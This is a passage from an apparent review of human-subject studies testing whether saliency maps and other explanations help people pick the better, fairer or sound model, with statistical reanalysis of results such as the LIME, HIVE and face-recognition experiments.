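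People who guess would average 0. VGG-16 averaged 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation picture by the Grad-CAM map and so keeps fine detail only where the map is bright. Those averages clearly favour the better network, but they don't show how many people preferred it. An average of 1.00 could mean that everyone called VGG-16 slightly more reliable, or that three-quarters called it clearly more reliable and the rest clearly less reliable.

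### What made those differences easy to see?

The worse religion classifier relied on header words, including "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A person can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with belief in God without knowing any machine learning. The task required only a basic knowledge of religion, which the participants had.

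In the most successful version, people also saw six documents picked by an algorithm so that their explanations together covered as many of the generally important words as possible, with little repetition. People did worse with six random documents. But most still chose correctly in every version, even when LIME was replaced by a cruder method that removes the most influential words one at a time until the output changes. The flaw was apparently obvious enough that almost any list of influential words exposed it.

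Alqaraawi and colleagues object that the LIME experiment had no significance tests and no control group, so people might have done just as well without explanations. The missing tests hardly matter when 89 of 100 people chose the same classifier. The missing control group matters more, but people in it would have seen only the documents and the classifiers' outputs. Since the worse classifier labelled more newsgroup posts correctly, they would probably have picked the better one 50% of the time or less.

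A later experiment with text shows how much the earlier result depended on the model's flaw. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) highlighted the words or phrases behind two classifiers' outputs and asked people which classifier was more reasonable. The weaker classifiers had no single absurd flaw. One, which sorted product reviews into positive and negative, had gone through its training data once instead of eight times. Another, which sorted abstracts of scientific papers by field, had been trained on a narrower range of topics than the test contained. Each scored about nine points out of 100 below its better counterpart.

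A correct choice earned the explanation method 1 point if the person was confident and half a point if not. A wrong choice lost it the same amount, and "no preference" scored 0. On the product reviews, the best of seven explanation methods averaged 0.07, which was not significantly better than highlighting words at random. LIME averaged −0.02. Three crowd workers answered each question, and they agreed with one another barely more often than they would have by chance. They seem to have been guessing rather than sharing a mistaken idea of what a good classifier relies on.

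Graduates and postgraduate students in relevant subjects judged the abstracts, with somewhat better results. Two methods, LRP and the related DeepLIFT, averaged 0.24 and 0.22 when they highlighted phrases in abstracts that both classifiers had labelled correctly. When both classifiers were wrong, neither method scored above zero. Another method, which imitates the network with decision trees, scored −0.22 on the correctly labelled abstracts, meaning that people tended to choose the worse classifier. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suspect this happened because people prefer explanations with more highlighted text, and this method usually highlighted less for the better classifier.

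LIME worked very well for one pair of text classifiers and failed for two other pairs. Part of the reason may be that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni showed one text at a time, with at most three highlighted fragments per classifier, so people had less information. People can also use a list of words to spot a classifier that relies on "Posting" far more easily than one that has learned roughly the right words but weighs them badly.

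With photographs, it is harder to tell what people responded to. In Adebayo and colleagues' tests, Guided Backpropagation produced much the same picture after a network had lost everything it had learned. If that is also true of VGG-16, an untrained copy might have averaged close to the trained network's 1.00. The workers may have preferred the look of VGG-16's pictures, and VGG-16 happened to be the more accurate network. An experiment with only one pair of networks can't distinguish that preference from an understanding of the explanations.

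Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, used the same two designs and a more modern one, the Swin Transformer. Swin correctly classified 84.1% of test photographs, AlexNet 56.5% and the third network 71.6%. Sixty people from outside AI research saw explanations for five photographs that all three networks labelled the same way. They had to pick the network that would be most accurate on new photographs, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

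The researchers had chosen photographs for which the more accurate networks also had the more sensible explanations, to test whether people understood the maps and not whether the maps were informative. Even so, two groups who saw LIME maps both scored 36%. One group then spent 15 minutes studying material about the method and scored 32%. Grad-CAM gave the best results of the four methods, and the differences between methods were larger than chance would explain. However, the 60 participants were divided among three kinds of instruction and four methods, so each combination had only about five people.

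This result tempers the 89% in the original LIME experiment. LIME highlights words in a text and patches in a photograph. A patch of fur or sky has no obvious meaning by itself, so the viewer has to work out what the network found there before judging whether it was sensible to use.

### Heatmaps drawn to give away the answer

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited 43 people with some machine learning experience and included a group that saw no explanations. They trained two copies of an image network to report whether a photograph contained a bus or a train. One copy learned from correct examples. For the other, every photograph labelled as containing a bus or a train actually showed a car, van or truck, so it became in effect a car detector. The researchers chose such an extreme flaw to give heatmaps a good chance of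 revealing it.

Participants first studied 32 photographs along with each network's output and confidence. They then answered 15 questions. In twelve, they judged which network was more likely to be right about a particular photograph. In the other three, they chose which network a company should install at a station, given whether the company was more worried about false alarms or missed vehicles.

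Some groups saw Grad-CAM maps, and others saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of a photograph. A third kind of map, the "oracle", came from no explanation method at all. Im and colleagues drew it by rule to give away the answer:

- If a network reported a bus or train, its map highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangular area if the photograph had no vehicle.
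- If it reported none, its map highlighted some other object.
- If the networks agreed, both maps highlighted the same object, more brightly for the more confident network.

Each kind of map appeared either only with the 32 examples or with the test questions too. The group without maps answered 67.8% of the questions correctly. The other six groups scored as follows:

| Maps | Shown only with the examples | Shown with the examples and the test |
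|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

None of these scores differed significantly from 67.8% after Im and colleagues corrected for making six comparisons. This is weak evidence that the maps are useless, because each group had only five to seven members. Im and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed very small improvements, but they could easily have missed large ones too. With 90 answers per group, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if it was at least about 21 percentage points. Even this calculation treats each person's 15 answers as independent, as do the published margins of error.

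Even without a comparison, the oracle result shows that people can misunderstand an explanation that contains the full answer. A viewer who knew the three rules could have answered every question about individual photographs correctly. Participants had to work the rules out from 32 examples, and they still got about a quarter of the questions wrong. Their written comments show how differently they read the maps. One thought the better network looked for "long horizontal smears", while another thought the car detector looked for "any coherent object in the image".

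SmoothGrad maps may also lower people's scores when shown during the test. People who had seen the maps only with the examples got 80.0% right, the best score of any group, whereas those who also had them during the test got 48.9%, the worst. The difference between this lowest score and that of the group without maps narrowly missed significance (p = 0.010, against a threshold of 0.0083 for six comparisons). If answers from the same person have a correlation of just 0.05, that p-value rises to about 0.05, so the apparent harm may be due to chance.

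There is a plausible reason for this, though. Of the people who had maps only with the examples, 39% said they compared new photographs with similar ones they had seen before, but only 6% of those who had maps during the test mentioned doing this. They mostly described drawing a conclusion from each map. If a network has already mistaken several cars for buses, those mistakes are probably a better guide to how it will classify the next car than a new heatmap is. Two people in the low-scoring SmoothGrad group described the maps in opposite ways, one writing that the car detector treated more pixels as important and the other that it was the more focused of the two.

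Im and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people describe the models, but when people chose between the two networks, only the oracle maps helped them do this. Five of the 12 people with oracle maps mentioned that one network raised false alarms over cars or other vehicles. Only three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM did, about the same proportion as the one in six without maps. With such small numbers, even the oracle's advantage over the real methods could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09).

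A second task in the same study was to predict whether a single network's output would change when part of a photograph was blurred. Again, no kind of map significantly improved accuracy. Five of the six people without maps noticed that if the network had found no bus or train in the sharp photograph, blurring didn't change its answer. Only three of the 24 people with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps mentioned this, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.002). Some of the 24 instead offered elaborate theories, such as that the network looked for streaks of similar colour. The maps seem to have distracted people from the simpler pattern, which was the most useful fact about the network.

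### Choosing the fairer model

In all of these experiments, participants judged which model was more accurate or more reasonable. Fairness is harder to judge in one respect, because a biased model can work well for most people. Its explanations then look odd only for the group it fails, if at all.

The explanations may also lack the necessary information. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech detectors, using calculations instead of human viewers. It found that explanations based on the input, such as scores for individual words, were an unreliable way to select the fairest of several candidate models. Since no human judgement was involved, training people to read such explanations better would not solve the problem.

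Rodrigues and colleagues asked participants in the face-recognition experiment a question about fairness. The fair model was trained on synthetic faces. The biased model described earlier was trained with dark-skinned faces shown only from the front, and a second biased model was trained with light-skinned faces shown only from the front.

Participants favoured the fair model over the one with the dark-skinned pose bias in 52.8% of trials, which is compatible with guessing (p = 0.36). They favoured the model with the light-skinned pose bias over the fair model in 58.1% of trials (p = 0.005). Their confidence did not indicate which model was fair. Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of this kind don't reliably expose bias in the training data and can sometimes mislead non-experts.

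The second result is more worrying. These participants chose the fair model only 41.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### How firm is the reversal?

The published percentages and p-values fit a little over 300 choices per pairing, or about eight per person. The two pairings therefore account for only about half of the 1,280 comparisons that participants made. If they had split all 1,280 equally, the p-values would have been about 0.17 and 0.00005.

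Assuming 310 independent choices per pairing, the 52.8% has a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 58%. The corresponding sensitivity, d′, is 0.10, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.30. The experiment therefore rules out that viewers like these could easily recognise the fair model in this pairing, but it doesn't rule out a slight ability to do so or a slight tendency to get it wrong.

For the pairing with the light-skinned pose bias, the fair model's share of 41.9% gives a d′ of −0.29 (interval −0.49 to −0.09), a small effect by the usual standards. But the negative sign suggests that viewers noticed a real difference between the maps and failed only at the last of the five links, interpreting that difference.

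The weak point of this argument is the assumption that all 310 choices were independent. With about eight choices per person in each pairing, the correction for repeated answers depends on r, the correlation between two answers from the same person:

| Correlation r | Equivalent independent choices | p-value for the 58.1% result | 95% interval for choosing the biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 310 | 0.005 | 53% to 64% |
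| 0.05 | about 230 | 0.015 | 52% to 64% |
| 0.1 | about 185 | 0.03 | 51% to 65% |
| 0.2 | about 130 | 0.07 | 50% to 67% |

The result stops being significant at the 5% level when r reaches about 0.16. Correlations of this size are quite possible. An r of 0.1 would mean that people's individual rates of choosing the biased model typically lie between about 42% and 74%, which is not an extreme spread when everyone has to invent their own way of reading a heatmap. Also, because there were two pairings to test, a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.025, which the reversal meets if r is 0.05 but not if r is 0.1.

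So the reversal is probably real for these models and viewers, but the evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.005 suggests. The same correction makes the 52.8% result even less informative. With an r of 0.1, its interval widens to between 46% and 60%.

Participants chose the fair model about 11 percentage points more often against one biased model than against the other, a gap that is also unlikely to be chance if the answers are independent (p ≈ 0.006). If they had only liked or disliked the fair model's maps, they should have leaned the same way in both pairings. They may have judged by some visual quality, possibly unrelated to fairness, that was strongest in the maps of the model with the light-skinned pose bias, weaker in the fair model's maps and perhaps weakest in those of the other biased model.

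Participants may have systematically preferred one model's maps, or they may have tried to reason about bias and taken the wrong feature of the maps as a sign of it. Either would produce a negative d′, so their choices alone can't show which happened. The choices also can't show that a pose bias affecting light-skinned faces generally produces more appealing maps than one affecting dark-skinned faces. The experiment had only one model of each kind, so the appeal of a model's maps may have come from an accident of its training.

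This kind of error is harder to correct than guesswork. The usual remedy for unreliable judges is to add more judges and take a majority vote, which works if each judge is right slightly more often than not. But in the pairing where participants went wrong, they chose the fair model only 41.9% of the time. If 25 auditors voted independently, each with that chance of being right, the majority would choose the fair model only about one time in five.

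## Can people recognise a flawed model, or predict its behaviour, from explanations?

Overseers often have to judge a single model without a second set of heatmaps for comparison. Researchers have tested people on several versions of this task, from naming what a model relies on to deciding whether to follow its advice. Most participants were crowd workers or people with some technical training, and nearly all the models classified images.

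### What is the model relying on?

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a caption at the bottom. For one network the caption always named the object, while for others a random word replaced it some or all of the time. A network could therefore learn from the picture, the caption or both. The researchers checked which it used by testing it on photographs without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it had been using the picture.

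Fifty crowd workers then looked at saliency maps for one of these networks. In each of six tasks, they saw four photographs with maps from either Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, and rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales. They gave the higher rating to the more important one 52% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, though the exact figure is uncertain because workers could rate both the same. If all 300 judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the workers' result runs from about 46% to 58%.

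The networks relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs, but workers who saw maps from the network with accurate captions thought the caption mattered more. The two kinds of map never both conveyed the right answer, so people's conclusions about a network depended on which method had produced the map. This should have been an easy case for saliency maps, since a caption, unlike head pose, occupies a definite part of the image.

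The same paper introduced TCAV, a method that directly measures a network's reliance on a concept. To test how much a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, then trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart from the network's internal activity. This gives a direction in which the activity becomes "more striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's zebra score. In the caption experiment, TCAV scores closely matched what the networks relied on. But the workers saw only saliency maps, so the experiment did not test whether people understand TCAV scores better than saliency maps.

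### Is the model fit for release?

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling software that recognises dog breeds. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% said they had experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of four breeds at a time, with a model's labels and saliency maps, and rated whether the model was ready for customers from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

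One model was sound and the others had defects. One defective model had random numbers in place of its last layer, and another had learned from shuffled labels. In a third test, the sound model had to label breeds that were not in its training data. People rejected the model in all three cases, mainly because the labels it gave were wrong.

The remaining defect was harder to spot. This model was trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. People judged it on photographs with the same backgrounds, so its labels were probably right and would not have revealed the defect. Adebayo and colleagues report that people were unsure about this model and did not clearly reject it.

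The average ratings show that this depended on the kind of map:

| Map | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People rated the flawed model much lower than the sound one with the first two kinds of map, but slightly higher with Integrated Gradients. The study's main conclusion is that people rely on a model's labels and not on its maps, but this fits only the cases where the labels were wrong. When the labels didn't help, people used the maps, and two of the three kinds worked fairly well. The experiment had no group without maps, so the odd backgrounds might themselves have made people suspicious. They can't explain the whole effect, though, because the photographs with Integrated Gradients maps had odd backgrounds too.

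Those testers did not know what kind of defect to expect. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a warning helps. A spurious correlation is a link in the training data between a label and an irrelevant feature, such as a hospital's tag on its X-rays. The researchers warned some of their 200 participants, but not others, that a model might rely on such features. About half had trained a model before.

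The task was again to rate dog-breed models for release. Some people saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw TCAV scores, and some saw the training photographs that had most influenced each output. A control group saw only the model's labels. The median ratings were as follows:

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
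| Labels only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training photographs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People with TCAV scores rated the flawed model one point below the sound one, whether or not they had a warning. The warning lowered both ratings by a point. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only people who had both TCAV scores and a warning rejected the flawed model, which is true if rejection means a median rating below 3. But the warning seems to have made people stricter with both models (a shifted criterion, in signal detection terms) rather than better at telling them apart (a gain in sensitivity). The warned group would block more flawed models and also hold up more sound ones.

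People with SmoothGrad maps also rated the flawed model a point lower, with or without a warning, while the control group did not. So the maps and scores may have helped a little even when people didn't know what to look for, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show how much. The influential photographs seem only to have made unwarned people more cautious, since they lowered the ratings of both models equally.

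The researchers also compared the explanations by calculation, using networks that estimated the age of children's bones from X-rays. When a network had learned to rely on a hospital tag, its saliency maps highlighted the tag. But maps from sound networks also gave the tag some weight when it was in the image, so a viewer who suspected a problem could easily conclude that a sound network relied on the tag. When the irrelevant feature was a blurred background, none of the saliency methods reliably revealed that a network depended on it. TCAV raised fewer false alarms, but it can only reveal reliance on a concept that someone has thought to test.

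*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective at revealing unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a way to score any kind of explanation on whether it can do this. A good score would mean that the explanation contains the necessary information, but a person would still have to find it.

### Is this output right?

Explanations can help an overseer check individual outputs only if they look different for right and wrong answers. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested this in 19 experiments with 50 crowd workers each. The experiments used photographs of either everyday objects or birds from a collection of 200 species. The researchers hid the class names so that people couldn't use their own knowledge to check the answer.

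Two of the four explanation types were heatmaps, one from Grad-CAM and one from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the image. The other two came from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, networks that compare parts of an image with patches from their training images. ProtoPNet adds up the similarities, while ProtoTree uses them to make a series of yes-or-no decisions.

In one task, people saw a single output with its explanation and said whether they thought the output was correct. They accepted about 60% of the wrong outputs. Kim, Meister and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, a tendency to believe whatever comes with an explanation. Treating acceptance of a right output as a hit and acceptance of a wrong one as a false alarm gives the sensitivity and criterion:

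| Explanation | Photographs | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 | −0.52 |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 | −0.44 |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 | −0.37 |
| Grad-CAM | Objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 | −0.34 |
| BagNet | Objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 | −0.39 |

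All six d′ values are small, though pooling people with different criteria makes them somewhat lower than a typical person's. The negative c values confirm that people accepted outputs readily. No group judged outputs without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations caused this. People may just assume that a computer is usually right.

The other task avoided this habit of saying yes by showing people four possible answers for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and asking them to choose the correct one. People averaged about 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. With Grad-CAM maps for birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network's own answer was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong.

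The researchers also asked people which of the four answers the network had given, and the results help explain this gap. With the same maps, people identified the network's answer 69.2% of the time when it was right and 53.6% of the time when it was wrong. The maps therefore showed quite well which answer the network favoured, but hardly showed whether that answer was correct. Someone who always picks the most convincing map will do well whenever the network does, but an overseer needs to notice when the network is wrong.

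BagNet always gives the answer whose heatmap contains the most evidence, so a viewer who could add up the colours would identify its answer every time. For birds, people identified it only 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, probably because the four heatmaps looked too much alike.

### What will the model do with a new photograph?

In forward simulation, people predict a model's output. This is a demanding test of understanding, especially if people see explanations only while they are learning about the model, because they then have to use what they have learned and can't read the answer off an explanation.

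Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar photographs with the network's results. Half also saw LRP maps for these photographs. Participants who saw the maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045).

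The network was right about six of the 14 photographs, so anyone who always expected a mistake would have scored 57.1%. People instead expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases. Across all groups, their answers give a d′ of about 0.6 for telling the network's successes from its mistakes, with a strong bias towards expecting success.

The maps seem to have helped people only in predicting the network's mistakes. The published averages imply that people with and without maps both predicted about 79% of its successes. When the network had missed an animal, people with maps predicted this 43.8% of the time, compared with about 30% for people without. When it had reported an animal that wasn't there, the figures were 49.2% and about 45%. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution against firm conclusions about particular kinds of error, because they didn't fully balance the order of the photographs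 or include any in which the network correctly reported no animal.

Maps also changed what people wrote about the network. Among people who saw maps, 83.9% of the features they thought the network was sensitive to were things a map could mark, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline, compared with 54.6% among people without maps. People without maps more often mentioned general properties such as colour and background. This effect is large compared with the gain of 5.6 percentage points in accuracy. A viewer can learn that a network uses horses' legs without knowing how it will classify a horse whose legs are hidden by long grass.

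Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found much bigger benefits in one setting and none in another. They recruited 1,150 crowd workers and, after screening, analysed the answers of 723. Each worker saw five example photographs with a network's outputs, and then predicted its outputs for seven new photographs without any explanation. They did this three times. There were three scenarios:

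- A network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass.
- Another network sorted leaves into two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape.
- A third network often confused two species of fox, and half of the photographs were ones it had got wrong.

Within each scenario, about 30 people saw maps from each of six methods. Another group saw no maps. A control group saw maps of what tends to catch the eye in a photograph, which had nothing to do with the network. Averaged over the three rounds, people predicted the outputs correctly as follows:

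| Scenario | No map | Unrelated map | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% (Grad-CAM) | 65.6% (plain gradient) |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% (SmoothGrad) | 79.6% (gradient times input) |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% (plain gradient) | 53.7% (Grad-CAM) |

Guessing would give 50%. For an unbiased viewer, the improvement with Grad-CAM in the husky scenario corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 0.6 to 1.9. This is one of the clearest successes in the literature, and comparison with the unrelated maps shows that the content of the Grad-CAM maps mattered. Three methods significantly improved predictions for huskies and three for leaves, but only SmoothGrad improved both, and none helped with foxes.

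### Why did maps help with huskies and not with foxes?

Colin and colleagues considered three explanations, one being that the maps of foxes were less faithful to the network. They tested this by deleting the pixels that each map marked as most important and measuring how far the network's score fell. The maps of foxes were no less faithful than the others, and the most faithful methods were often among the least useful to people.

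The complexity of the maps doesn't seem to explain the result for foxes. Simpler maps were more useful in the husky scenario, but the maps of foxes weren't noticeably more complex than those in the other scenarios. The researchers estimated each map's complexity from its compressed file size.

The third explanation fitted better. The viewer of a saliency map has to work out what the network found in the marked region. If the map marks snow behind a wolf and grass behind a husky, the answer is obvious. If it marks the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer doesn't know whether the network is responding to the ears' length, shape or colour. Colin and colleagues compared the regions that the maps marked for the two classes in each scenario, using LPIPS, the computed measure of visual similarity. The more alike those regions were, the less the maps helped. For the foxes, the similarity was high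 with every method.

The idea is plausible, but three scenarios are a small sample, and they differed in other ways. The husky network followed one simple rule that also accounted for its mistakes. The fox network may not have followed any rule that a person could learn from 15 examples, even with a perfect explanation. To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to vary how similar the two classes are while training networks to follow equally simple rules.

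If Colin and colleagues are right, saliency maps will work worst in the cases where overseers most need help. Even an unskilled overseer can easily spot a network that relies on snow. But saliency maps for the two face-recognition models in the earlier comparison would both mark parts of the same face, so the marked regions would look very similar.

### Does it matter which method draws the map?

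*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation in an experiment with 166 graduates in information and communication technology. For each of 12 object classes, participants saw three photographs with saliency maps. They then estimated what percentage of photographs in that class the network would label correctly, and predicted which of six further photographs it would get right.

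With Grad-CAM, the estimates were off by 18.1 percentage points on average. The error was 2.2 points larger with Guided Backpropagation and 3.2 points larger with LIME. In the second task, people with Grad-CAM maps were wrong on 37% of the photographs. They did significantly better than people with LIME, but not significantly better than people with Guided Backpropagation. The groups didn't differ in their trust or in how satisfied they were with the explanations.

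So Grad-CAM was the best of the three, but the experiment can't show that it helped, because no group did the tasks without maps. The network was a standard one that labels roughly three-quarters of such photographs correctly. If the photographs in the experiment were typical, someone who ignored the maps and always predicted success would have been right about three-quarters of the time.

Kares and colleagues also scored the maps on seven computed measures of quality. Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of them, although people did better with Grad-CAM. On some measures, better scores even went with worse human performance. With LIME, for example, people's estimates were worse for classes whose maps scored better on one test of faithfulness.

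### Should a person follow the output?

In practice, people often see explanations while making their own decisions. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 crowd workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Some worked alone, and others first saw an estimate from a good network. Some of those who saw the estimate also got an Integrated Gradients map from the same network. Others got a map from a flawed network that had learned to use the background, or a random map that marked areas near the edge of the picture, but their estimate still came from the good network.

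People working alone were off by 10.0 years on average, and seeing the estimate reduced this to 8.4. When a map was added to the estimate, the average error was 8.0 years with the real map, 8.5 with the flawed network's map and 8.7 with the random map. The differences between the four groups that saw the estimate were not significant. With about 830 guesses in each group, the experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, so any effect of the maps was probably small.

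The researchers measured trust by how closely people's guesses followed the network's estimate. Bad maps did not significantly reduce trust, although the confidence interval includes a drop of up to about one and a half years with random maps. Participants rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being clear and reasonable, compared with 5.37 for the real ones. One participant noticed that the network had found the face poorly, but accepted its estimates because the ages sounded about right.

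It was reasonable for people to keep trusting the estimates when the maps looked strange. The estimates were equally good in every group, so trusting them less would have led to worse guesses. The experiment shows that bad maps don't reduce people's trust, but it didn't test whether people would follow bad advice.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases included advice from a normal AI model, and others included advice from a model with a systematic bias, such as reporting pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw image explanations with the advice.

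Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have reduced the harm slightly, but even at the top of that range, the clinicians would have been less accurate than they were without AI.

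### When heatmaps helped experts

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues found that explanations clearly helped people working with an AI (*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, 2024). In one experiment, factory workers inspected electronic products for defects, and in another, radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Everyone had help from an AI, and some also saw heatmaps of the parts of the image that led to its output. The heatmaps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers and 4.7 points among the radiologists.

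Expertise alone can't explain the difference from the other studies, because Jabbour and colleagues' participants were professionals too. The difference between the tasks probably matters more. A defect or a lesion has a location, so a heatmap shows a specialist where to look, and the specialist can overrule the AI if the marked spot is clean. Knowing the location was similarly enough with the snow behind the wolves. But specialists have to infer the cause of respiratory failure from the whole X-ray and the patient's history, and an inappropriate reliance on age isn't visible at any one spot.

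The factory workers and radiologists were also judging products and patients, not the AI. They could do better with heatmaps without learning anything about how the AI worked or whether it was biased. Their results are good evidence that heatmaps help people inspect things, but much weaker evidence that an auditor could use heatmaps to decide whether a model is fit for use.

### Is the system unfair to some groups?

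*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a dashboard, FairAware, that shows how a model treats different groups of people, which none of these heatmaps did. FairAware reports how often an algorithm suggests job vacancies to people of different ages, genders, levels of education and so on. It also shows, for example, how often the suggestion would change if a candidate's gender were different. The researchers deliberately put biases into the data, which described 10,000 invented candidates.

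Most of the participants, who were 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers, correctly identified the most disadvantaged group for an attribute of their choice. Those who spent longer on the task did better, and nothing else the researchers measured predicted success. But on a test of how the dashboard and its measures worked, the median score was only 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards, so people could evidently find a bias without understanding the measures that revealed it.

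This is a better result than those for heatmaps, though the task was easier. The dashboard displays a score for each group, so people could find the disadvantaged one by comparing numbers, without having to infer unfairness from how the algorithm reached its outputs. Somebody has to choose which groups to compare, and such a tool requires data on how the algorithm treats many people. An auditor with that data has much less need of a heatmap.

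### How typical are these results?

Müller's review of user studies suggests that the mixture of small benefits and null results is normal. Saliency maps sometimes improved people's performance and sometimes worsened it, but often made no difference. Both the 21-point gain with huskies and a complete absence of benefit across every task are therefore unusual.

Alqaraawi and colleagues' maps helped only with the network's mistakes, which fits Müller's finding that maps help people answer questions about an AI mainly when its output is wrong. In *HIVE*, people did far better when the network was right, but the study measured how often people were correct with explanations, not how much the explanations helped. Its result is compatible with Müller's if people without explanations do even worse at catching mistakes.

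According to the review, the choice of explanation method had surprisingly little effect, which is consistent with the differences of two or three points in Kares and colleagues' experiment. What the comparison group saw mattered much more. This is a reason to be cautious about the caption experiment, *HIVE* and the 2020 study of dog-breed models, none of which had a group without explanations.

Müller found little evidence on how results vary with the type of participant. Researchers have mostly tested crowd workers and students on animals and household objects. Professional auditors might do better, particularly with training and more time, but the clinicians' results give no reason to assume so.

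## Is the difference missing from the explanation, or does the viewer miss it?

When people score close to 50%, either the explanations lack the information needed to tell which model is flawed, or they contain it and people fail to use it. In the first case, an auditor needs another explanation method or another kind of test. In the second, training, a clearer display or a program that analyzes the heatmaps might help.

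In one pairing of the face-recognition experiment, the result could have been near chance because the explanations didn't show the difference or because viewers missed it. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail when the marked regions look alike, but it is similarly unclear whether those regions would look alike to any viewer or only to people.

### Comparing people with the best possible viewer

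Vision scientists approach this question by comparing people with an ideal observer, whose score is the best any viewer could achieve. If the ideal observer scores 50%, people who score 50% could not have done better. If it scores 90% and people score 55%, the display contains information that people don't use.

Efficiency puts a number on the shortfall. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* gives the usual definition:

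efficiency = (human d′ / ideal d′)²

Squaring the ratio of the viewer's d′ to the ideal observer's gives the share of the available information that the viewer uses. Suppose a heatmap contains 100 independent, equally weak cues to the flawed model. As a viewer adds up more cues, the total evidence grows in proportion to their number, but its random spread grows only with the square root of their number, so d′ also grows with the square root. A viewer who uses one cue has a tenth of the d′ of the ideal observer, who uses all 100, and an efficiency of 1%.

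In an invented example, researchers train a classifier on heatmaps to do the auditor's job. The classifier correctly picks the fair model in 90% of forced choices, and people do in 55%. The forced-choice formula gives a d′ of √2 · z(0.90) = 1.81 for the classifier and √2 · z(0.55) = 0.18 for people. The efficiency is (0.18 / 1.81)², so people use about 1% of the information that the classifier uses. If the 55% comes from 780 independent answers, the margin of error on that 1% runs from about 0.1% to 3%.

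If the classifier had scored only 56%, the same people would have an efficiency of about 70%. Training them would be pointless, because they would have almost nothing left to learn from the maps.

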